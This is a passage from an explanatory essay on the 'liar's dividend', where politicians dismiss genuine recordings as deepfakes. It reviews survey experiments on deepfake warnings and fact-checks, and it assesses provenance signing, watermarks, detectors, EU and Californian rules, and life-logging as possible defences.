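A liar does better with an audience that is already suspicious, and several experiments measure that suspicion directly. In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger asked 5,724 Americans to sort eight news clips into real ones and deepfakes. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

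One of the real clips was leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president about a post-election deal. Half of Republicans judged it authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The parties also differed over flattering footage. Another real clip showed Donald Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans judged it authentic, compared with 58% of Democrats.

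No politician had denied anything in this experiment, so much of the doubt may come from a liar's own supporters. But participants were told to look for deepfakes, which few people do while scrolling through the news, so the percentages probably exaggerate everyday suspicion. That instruction doesn't explain the gaps between the parties as easily.

Chesney and Citron predicted that educating the public about deepfakes would increase the liar's dividend, and some evidence supports this. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found in two survey experiments that warnings led people to disbelieve real political videos. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-minute explainer on 897 Canadians in November 2023. The explainer showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story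 that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Participants then judged eight news items, each a headline with a picture, half of them genuine.

People who had watched the explainer had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had watched nothing, a difference of about four percentage points at these rates. They doubted genuine news as well as false news, and became no better at telling the two apart. In terms of the earlier formula, the explainer raised the viewer's estimate of f without making it more accurate. The effect is small, but people hear such warnings many times, and nobody has measured how the effects add up.

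Exposure to AI video seems to have a similar effect even when nobody is deceived. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement. The researchers measured these reactions within one session and did not test whether the doubt made anyone more willing to excuse a politician.

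### Trust in the media and the effect of fact-checks

Schiff and colleagues found that a single claim of misinformation left trust in the media no lower than silence did, for both text and video. They had expected trust to fall, which would have made things easier for the next liar. Trust may have had little room to fall, since only 23–33% of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that journalists had the story right. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in trust even when they compared a claim of misinformation with an apology.

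Participants in the German study who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less. The correlation was weak, and the distrust could as easily have caused the suspicion as resulted from it. No experiment has tested what happens after a politician claims for months that a recording is fake.

De Kleer (2024), in *Cry "Fake News" and Gain Support*, reports that fact-checks can eliminate the gains from lying, based on one additional group in the American survey of April 2021. Its members read the transcript, the politician's appeal to uncertainty and then a statement, supposedly from a non-partisan organisation, that the politician "did make the comments as originally reported". According to the *Supporting Material*, support was 0.08 standard deviations higher than in the silent group without the fact-check, and 0.01 lower with it.

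The result is encouraging, but the gain of 0.08 that the fact-check removed was itself only borderline significant. Conditions were also ideal for a correction, since everyone read it immediately after the lie, the politicians were no longer prominent, and none of them responded. When the researchers offered further material about spotting fakes, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on it, which suggests that few would look for a correction. The experiment involved text, where a checker can consult the recording. When the recording itself is in dispute, the checker first has to establish that it is genuine.

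The effect of a correction can also fade. In *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), an experiment with 1,841 people in Britain, a fact-check reduced belief in a false claim that immigration from the European Union harms the health service, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. The Dutch experiment shows that liars can imitate fact-checks, since a fake one made people doubt the Timmermans video.

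### How well the results apply to current AI video

The newest published denial experiment appears to date from early 2024, so the main tests predate today's video generators. In *Seeing is no longer Believing*, a student project at Maastricht University, Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell real videos from the output of 2025 models by Google and OpenAI. Participants were right 52.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clips had no sound and did not show political scandals, but a deepfake claim is easier to believe when the audience cannot tell real videos from fake ones.

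In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues warn that such claims may work better as awareness grows. As a rough estimate from their text results, if video became no more convincing than a written report, a deepfake claim might raise a politician's support by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. That is enough to matter in a close election but too little to save a politician whom most voters already want gone. The estimate assumes audiences do not also become more cynical about the claims.

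Some evidence suggests that audiences can be cynical about such claims. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording of himself as a deepfake and argued that anyone could now imitate a voice, "even those who are deceased". *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared the public replies to his post with replies to a post involving an actual deepfake. Ardol's post met with less trust and more uncertainty, and the study infers that his claim deceived fewer people. However, people who reply to a politician online are an unusual sample, and some of the uncertainty may have helped him.

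Ardol's recording and the Fouts tapes were audio, but none of the denial experiments used a sound recording. They therefore don't show whether a politician's denial of audio would work as well as denial of a transcript, or as poorly as denial of video did in 2022.

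## Whether provenance records and watermarks would help

In the denial experiments, viewers had to weigh a politician's word against evidence with no technical proof of its origin. Four kinds of tool might supply that proof: provenance records, watermarks, fingerprints and detectors. Most were built to expose fakes rather than to defend genuine recordings against liars, and a tool can do one of these jobs well and be almost useless for the other.

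### What each tool can prove

A provenance record is cryptographically signed data attached to a file, which states where the file came from and how people edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe how it works. For a photograph taken with a suitable camera, the steps are roughly these:

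1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes. It stores the hash with details such as the device and the time, and signs the result with a secret key.
2. Editing software that supports the standard adds what the editor changed and where, then signs the new version.
3. A website or app that receives the file computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It also checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.
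4. If everything matches, the app can show the viewer the file's history.

A match between a file and its signed provenance record proves that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but not that the signer told the truth. A camera will sign a picture of a staged event or of a screen playing a deepfake. Records are also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy them and some social media sites strip them from uploads.

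An AI generator adds a watermark by slightly changing the pixels or the sound. The right decoder can often find the watermark even after somebody has altered the file. But skilled attackers can remove watermarks with little loss of quality, and anyone running an open-source model can avoid adding one.

A fingerprint is a code computed from the content of a file, designed to stay the same after small changes. A checker looks for a match in a database of known files, which can reveal that a clip presented as new is old footage. Two different pictures can share a fingerprint, so a person has to confirm the match. Fingerprints don't help with a secret recording that surfaces for the first time, because the database holds nothing to compare it with.

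A detector can check a file without a provenance record, a watermark or a stored copy for comparison. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's detectors are about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Some detectors catch fewer than 30% of fakes when someone deliberately tries to fool them.

A watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a file, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the file is genuine. In the earlier example, a recording raised a viewer's belief from 50% to 83%. If 80% of fakes carried a detectable watermark, an unmarked recording would raise that belief to 96%. But people who forge evidence against politicians have good reason to avoid watermarks, and if only 20% of their fakes carried one, an unmarked recording would raise it to just 86%. Among these tools, only a reliable provenance record made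 at the moment of capture is direct evidence that a recording is genuine. Young and colleagues likewise conclude that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that it is fake.

### Judging by eye or by AI

When a picture has no provenance record or watermark, people judge it by how it looks. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested such judgments with the kind of photographs people submit in everyday legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs and used six AI generators to imitate each one. Then 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each, half of them genuine.

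Participants wrongly rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs and accepted 34.6% of the fakes. They did worst on genuine receipts, rejecting 51.3% of them. They flagged only 48.5% of the pictures from the most convincing generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, not far above the 35.8% for genuine photographs. A viewer's sense that a picture looks fake is therefore weak evidence that it is. If a third of viewers doubt a genuine photograph before anyone denies it, a liar can more easily persuade people that it is fake. However, these participants knew that some of the images might be fake, so they were probably more suspicious than usual.

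Four general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, never rejected a genuine photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini 3 Pro Image. A verdict of "real" from such a model is therefore almost useless against a liar who calls genuine evidence fake. If someone is 83% sure that a picture is genuine, and the model passes every genuine picture and 94% of fakes, a pass should raise their confidence only to 84%.

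A verdict of "fake" would have been strong evidence of fakery in this test, but the test used still photographs, mostly of objects. Grok, which was not among the four models tested, called genuine videos of Netanyahu AI-generated.

### The case for signing at capture

Supporters of provenance records want to certify genuine recordings instead of relying on catching fakes. Suppose the news crew who filmed Brigitte Macron pushing her husband had used a camera that signs its footage. Checking the signature would have taken seconds. To call the file AI-generated, the Élysée would have had to claim that somebody had broken the camera's security, stolen its key or filmed a screen. Experts can investigate a specific charge like that, but nobody can refute the remark that anything can be faked these days.

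*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance records can raise confidence in the files that have them even if most of the internet remains unlabelled. It recommends starting where authenticity matters most, with official announcements, widely seen news, election information and evidence for courts. This is sensible, but newsrooms and governments will mainly attach these records to what they choose to publish. Many damaging recordings come from people the subject did not expect to be recording, such as Guy Reffitt's son or whoever taped Jim Fouts.

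Cameras are also harder to secure than supporters suggest. Young and colleagues studied publishers' use of a provenance record, a watermark and a fingerprint together. Allowing for attacks and errors, they found 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks. Only 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one that was signed. In those 20, either the record is still attached and matches the file, or the record is missing but a watermark leads the checker to a stored copy that matches.

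A watermark partly solves the problem of provenance records being stripped from files. But a file still has to match its signed record exactly, so a copy that a messaging app has compressed will fail the check even if the original was signed. Fingerprints tolerate compression, but a fingerprint match alone never justifies high confidence.

These results assume that the file was made and signed in a secure data centre, which suits an AI company labelling its own output. Cameras and laptops are less secure because their owners may tamper with them. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results unless the signing happens in protected hardware. They think the problem is fairly manageable on current phones and especially hard on PCs. When a liar calls a genuine recording fake, the person relying on it needs certification that it came from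 a camera, but for now the technology is better at certifying that AI output came from AI.

A provenance record must also last. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, points out that someone may need to find and interpret a record after its signing key has been revoked or the issuer's status has changed. This matters for politicians because their scandals often involve recordings made years earlier.

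### What happens to recordings without a signature

The main objection is that signing could make unsigned recordings less believable. In the earlier example, the starting belief was 50%, and the chance of a recording was 0.5 if the event happened and 0.1 if it did not. If 80% of genuine recordings are signed and no fakes are, the chance of an unsigned recording if the event happened falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This is the same as the chance if it did not happen, so an unsigned recording would leave the belief at 50%.

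| Recording | Belief after seeing it | Belief after a denial that 40% of the guilty would make |
|---|---|---|
| Any recording, when nobody signs | 83% | 67% |
| Signed, when 80% of genuine recordings are | 100% | 100% |
| Unsigned, when 80% of genuine recordings are | 50% | 29% |

An unsigned recording now gives the viewer no evidence either way, and a denial that once left the accusation probably true now leaves it probably false. Signing still helps on average. Before any denial, average belief in genuine recordings rises from 83% to 90%, and belief in a fake falls from 83% to 50%, which protects innocent people. But the harm falls entirely on people whose genuine recordings are unsigned.

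Some people with genuine evidence will have no provenance record for it, because they have an old phone, must stay anonymous, or have only a copy that lost its record when somebody shared it. WITNESS, in *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), warns that courts could dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic data, and that critics of powerful people may have to choose between visibility and safety. Authoritarian governments could pass laws requiring people to attach their identity to what they publish, or could identify them from details such as a device's identification number. WITNESS therefore wants records to show how a file was made, not who made it, and says that people should not automatically discredit content without a record.

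Whether viewers should ignore a missing signature depends on who usually signs. If only 10% of genuine recordings from a war zone are signed, an unsigned one still has an 82% chance of being genuine, almost as high as if nobody signed. Press photographers may sign 80% of their genuine recordings, but viewers are wrong to expect the same of a villager with a cheap phone. If nearly everyone in some setting does sign, a missing signature is a reason for doubt, and telling viewers to ignore it would help forgers. A fair rule would depend on whether the witness could easily have signed.

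Ordinary viewers may not make that distinction. Young and colleagues, whose employer helped to create the standard, think people may grow more sceptical of files without records as records become common. They suggest that checking tools may then need to show explicitly when they cannot establish a file's origin, and that footage of abuses filmed by ordinary citizens may need other evidence to support it.

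### When an accurate record misleads

Provenance tools can also help a liar dismiss genuine evidence. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. In one example, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but a crude checker labels the whole photograph AI-generated. The accused can then cite a neutral-looking label instead of relying on their own word.

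This can happen without an attacker, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. Young and colleagues propose showing viewers the original picture, where possible, and the region that changed, so that they can judge whether the edit matters. They also recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results. This should reduce mistaken labels, but more genuine files will appear with no supporting information.

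Viewers' response to a good display is less certain. Much of the relevant research concerns labels that warn about AI, which convey a different message from a record showing that footage came from a camera. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, reviews two experiments in which warnings made people more sceptical of both real and deepfake videos. In another experiment, labels lowered trust even in true headlines because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

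A label vouching for a genuine recording could plausibly have the opposite effect, but these results don't establish that. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns that viewers may also mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true. Young and colleagues say research is still needed on how people respond to a mixture of files with and without records. The objection about unsigned recordings depends on how people actually respond, since the arithmetic gives only what a careful viewer should believe.

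### Adoption and law in late 2026

Several cameras and at least one phone can now digitally sign what they record, and some AI generators watermark what they make. Most new legal duties apply to the generators.

| Measure | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that sign, such as the Google Pixel 10, Nikon Z6 III and Leica M11-P | On sale | Helps to prove genuine recordings |
| Generators that watermark, such as Google's and Tencent's | In use | Marks fakes |
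| EU AI Act: providers must mark AI output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Marks fakes |
| EU AI Act: people and firms using AI must label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Marks fakes |
| California: providers must put hidden marks in AI output and offer a public checking tool | August 2026 | Marks fakes |
| California: large platforms must keep and display provenance data | January 2027 | Both |
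| California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders must offer a provenance option | January 2028 | Helps to prove genuine recordings |

The European dates come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page about a voluntary code for complying with the law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave older systems a later deadline, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That extension has now run out, as the Polish magazine iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the day it ended. Under the code, providers should generally use several layers of marking, and fines for breaking the law can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

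None of these European duties gives a witness a way to prove that a recording is genuine. They may help a little by making it easier to rule out fakes from well-known generators, but a determined forger can use a model whose developer ignores the law. Visible marks are especially easy to remove. Tencent's image generator stamps one in the corner of each picture, and Tan and colleagues kept it out of their experiment by masking the bottom 8% of the image.

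California's law also covers cameras and the platforms that strip out records. The dates in the table come from Young and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026, when the legislature was still amending the law. They warn that the law's requirement for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is not technically feasible. They also worry that platforms may have to display older, unsigned kinds of metadata that anyone can edit. An accused politician could then dismiss a genuine photograph by pointing to a false date in its metadata.

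Even a well-designed camera rule will take years to have much effect, because it gives users an option that many will leave switched off and doesn't cover the phones they already own.

### Life-logging as an alibi

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron considered a more drastic alternative to authenticating recordings. They predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs", which would continuously store a customer's location, surroundings and perhaps communications in a form that nobody could alter. A victim of a deepfake could then produce a certified alibi, which the company would quickly pass to social media platforms. They expected the first customers to be politicians and celebrities, whose livelihoods depend on their reputations, and thought employers might require some staff to take part.

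Logs that could clear people of false accusations would be sold to protect the innocent, but they would also make lying harder. Suppose the odds that an event happened are 5 to 1 after a recording appears, and that everyone accused denies it. If 80% of innocent people could produce a log that cleared them and no guilty person could, a denial without a log would raise the odds to 25 to 1. A politician who called a genuine recording fake would have to explain why the log was missing.

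An innocent person who kept no log of their life because they didn't want to be tracked would look suspicious. Chesney and Citron cite the legal scholar Scott Peppet, who warned of an "unraveling" of privacy: as more people give up their privacy voluntarily, others infer that those who refuse have something to hide. The same inference harms the owner of an unsigned recording, but here it applies to a person's whole life. People who kept no log would lose privacy anyway, because other people's logs would capture them.

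The companies would hold detailed records of behaviour and might be tempted to exploit them. Investigators with a warrant could find offences besides the one they were looking into, or embarrassing facts to use as leverage. Chesney and Citron accept that widespread life-logging might do more good than harm if strict laws governed access to the data, but they urge caution about encouraging it.
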